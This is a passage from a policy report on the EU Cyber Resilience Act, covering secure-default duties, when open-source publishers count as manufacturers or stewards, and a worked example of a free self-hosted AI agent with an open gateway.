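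Other duties in the European Union text support this one. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and must protect against unauthorised access. Where applicable, it must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out, and its instructions must explain how to opt out, which is a small version of the "loosening guide" that CISA recommended.

The duty to ship without known vulnerabilities may also apply to some unsafe defaults. GitHub's advisory listed Ray's lack of a default token check as a vulnerability, even though users could turn the check on. A company that sold software with a default like that could find it hard to argue that the product had no known vulnerabilities.

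Security rules of this kind would not require a printer company to turn on Marlin's heating check, because the check guards against faults such as a sensor falling out of its block, not attacks. Those faults fall under the laws on machinery and general product safety.

The Act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and its main duties, including secure defaults, start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that a manufacturer now has 24 hours to report a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report later. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

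The secure-default duty will reach old software more slowly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that a version of a program goes on the market once, when the manufacturer first supplies it commercially. Later downloads don't count as new releases, and updates count only if they modify the product substantially. If a manufacturer substantially modifies a product from before the Act applies, only the modified part has to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group. A program first sold in November 2027, before the Act applies, might therefore keep an unsafe default for years.

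### Who has to comply

Whether open-source software falls under the Act depends mainly on how its publisher makes money from it. The table follows Orrick's summary of the guidance.

| Who supplies the software, and how | Position under the Act | Must the defaults be secure? |
|---|---|---|
| A company or individual charges for it | Manufacturer | Yes |
| A company gives away a free version of open-source software it also sells | Steward of the free version | No |
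| A foundation supports free software meant for commercial use | Steward | No |
| An individual gives it away | Outside the Act | No |
| A programmer contributes code to someone else's project | Outside the Act | No |

A "steward" is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without putting it on the market. According to OpenSSF, an industry-backed foundation for open-source security, a steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents. The policy must encourage secure development, but none of these duties requires a particular default setting. Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach, but the European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines.

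Free software can still count as commercial. OpenSSF's examples are publishers who charge for ready-to-run copies, use the program to sell other services, or release updates only to donors. But Orrick reports that publishers can offer optional training or support without bringing a free program under the Act.

The introduction to the regulation lists donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but exempts donations accepted without intent to profit. Under the guidance, a donation link isn't evidence of that intent, even if donations exceed costs. The guidance isn't binding, though, and a court could read the regulation more strictly.

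The legal basis for the treatment of free company versions is even weaker. The English text defines a steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer", and OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* concludes that a steward can't also be a manufacturer. Fermigier points out that the French text has "other than *the* manufacturer", which would let a company be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product. The guidance lets a company hold both roles even for two editions of one program. All the language versions have equal legal force, so this arrangement, the most common among companies that sell open-source software, depends on guidance that the Commission can revise.

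To get this treatment, a company must also publish the code openly under a suitable licence. MongoDB's free edition may not qualify, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept the licence the company has used since 2018.

### A self-hosted agent under the Act

Suppose a programmer in Lyon publishes a free AI agent. By default, its gateway lets anyone connect without a login, and the agent runs commands without approval. She has a donation page and sometimes charges companies for training.

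She has no duties under the Act, however many people install the agent. If she began taking a commission on paid add-ons sold through it, she would probably count as a manufacturer, because she would be using the program to make money from other services. She would then have to ship it with a secure configuration, even though the code and the danger were the same as before.

Next, she hands the project to a non-profit foundation, and companies start to build products on it. The foundation probably becomes a steward, which needs a security policy and a way to receive reports of flaws but can leave the gateway open. Under the European Union text, a non-profit's development of open-source software isn't commercial if the organisation uses all its earnings after costs for non-profit purposes, so the foundation could earn money from the agent without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

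Finally, a company that packages the agent with an installer and sells it to European households from January 2028 is a manufacturer, and it can't blame the foundation's default for an open gateway. According to Orrick, the company doesn't have to ensure that each free component complies on its own, but it must check those components and make its own product comply in full. It must also handle vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years.

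The company would almost certainly have to require a login, which is little trouble for the user. The Act is less clear about permissions. Manufacturers must base their measures on a risk assessment, and the company could argue that approval prompts would spoil the product, since running commands is much of what the customer is paying for. But Orrick notes that manufacturers can't decide what is acceptable based on their own commercial strategy or costs, and may have to change what a product does if they can't otherwise deal with a risk. An authority might reasonably insist on a sandbox or on narrower permissions at first.

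Technical standards should eventually settle some of these questions. Fermigier reported in September 2026 that the EU had not yet published any of the harmonised standards that would give manufacturers an accepted way to show compliance.

The Act would generally not cover a company that ran the same agent on its own servers and sold access through a browser, because, according to Orrick, it applies to software supplied for users to run themselves. Other EU rules apply to many cloud companies, but the Act's duty to provide secure default settings would generally apply to this company only if it packaged the agent for self-hosting.

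### Do the duties deter volunteers?

Open-source developers objected strongly to the Commission's first proposal in 2022, arguing that volunteers who couldn't pay for a risk assessment or a lawyer might stop publishing. The Python Software Foundation, which runs the main public library of Python code, warned in 2023 that it might be held responsible for products built by companies that had never paid it.

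The dispute was mostly about the meaning of "commercial activity". The original proposal exempted non-commercial open source, but developers feared they could lose the exemption by charging for support or accepting money from companies. In the final text, lawmakers stated that software isn't commercial if its publisher doesn't monetise it, that outside funding doesn't make it commercial, and that the Act doesn't apply to people who only contribute code. They also created the steward category so that foundations would not have to meet a manufacturer's duties.

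Those changes answer most of the objection. OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* tells maintainers of unmonetised projects "you don't have to do anything at all because of the CRA", and adds that this covers almost all open-source projects. The Eclipse Foundation also concluded that most volunteer-run projects are not manufacturers under the CRA.

A law can still discourage people it doesn't apply to. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports OpenSSF's warning that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act's deadline and unaware of it. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because many of them have nothing to prepare. But some who sell a product or run a foundation may not know they have duties, and others may abandon a project out of needless fear.

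Volunteers will also get some work indirectly. Manufacturers have to check the free components they use, and the FreeBSD Foundation, which describes itself as a steward, expects them to ask for more documentation and faster handling of vulnerabilities. Maintainers are free to ignore these requests, but receiving them from fifty companies is still a burden for an unpaid person. Fermigier lists who will pay maintainers as one of the open questions. Companies that support a project only occasionally worry that they may have steward duties. The Cybersecurity Coalition had asked for confirmation that these companies are exempt, but the final guidance does not provide it.

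It is not known whether these laws have reduced the supply of free software. Volunteers have always abandoned projects, so a count of abandoned projects would not show the laws' effect. A better measure would compare how often maintainers stop work before and after December 2027, and whether that rate changes more in Europe than elsewhere, though both groups may have European users and so face the same requests.

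### Free tools outside the law

The exemption that protects volunteers also covers some of the most dangerous tools. The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions and how many people run it, not on its price. A free AI agent with 500,000 users could legally ship with no login, while a paid clock app that connects to the internet would need a secure configuration. Free insulin-dosing software and drone autopilots that volunteers publish are also exempt, except where another law applies.

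Unsafe copies of software can also fall outside the Act's requirements. Hosting open-source software in a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so the Act doesn't require Docker Hub to correct the MongoDB images that listen on every network address. The people who published those images for free probably have no duties under the Act either.

Extending the Act to every popular project would formally close this gap but be hard to enforce. A project's author may live outside the EU or be unable to pay a fine, and existing copies would stay in circulation, as they did with gun files. Comma.ai gave its driving software away after a regulator questioned its planned product, and a stricter law could similarly push developers to release code less formally. The printer-blocking laws in New York and California avoid burdening volunteers by putting the duty on companies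 that make or sell printers, though a block is much harder to build than a login.

Businesses between the project and the user are easier to regulate. Many people get free software from a company that has packaged it, preinstalled it on a device or prepared it for rented servers. The Act already covers companies that sell the packaged software or the device in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act covers installations prepared for rented servers, because a rented server with an agent on it is partly a product and partly a service. Rules for these installations could still matter more than rules for an agent's developers, because so many of the exposed OpenClaw gateways were on a few cloud services. European rules would apply only to the installations that those services offer in Europe.

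The European Union text also lets any public or private organisation set stricter security requirements for the products it buys or uses. A hospital or ministry could refuse to run an agent unless its gateway has a login and its tools run in a sandbox, even if the agent is free and its author has no legal duties. That would protect the organisation and the people whose data it holds, but someone who installs the same agent at home would still get the author's defaults.
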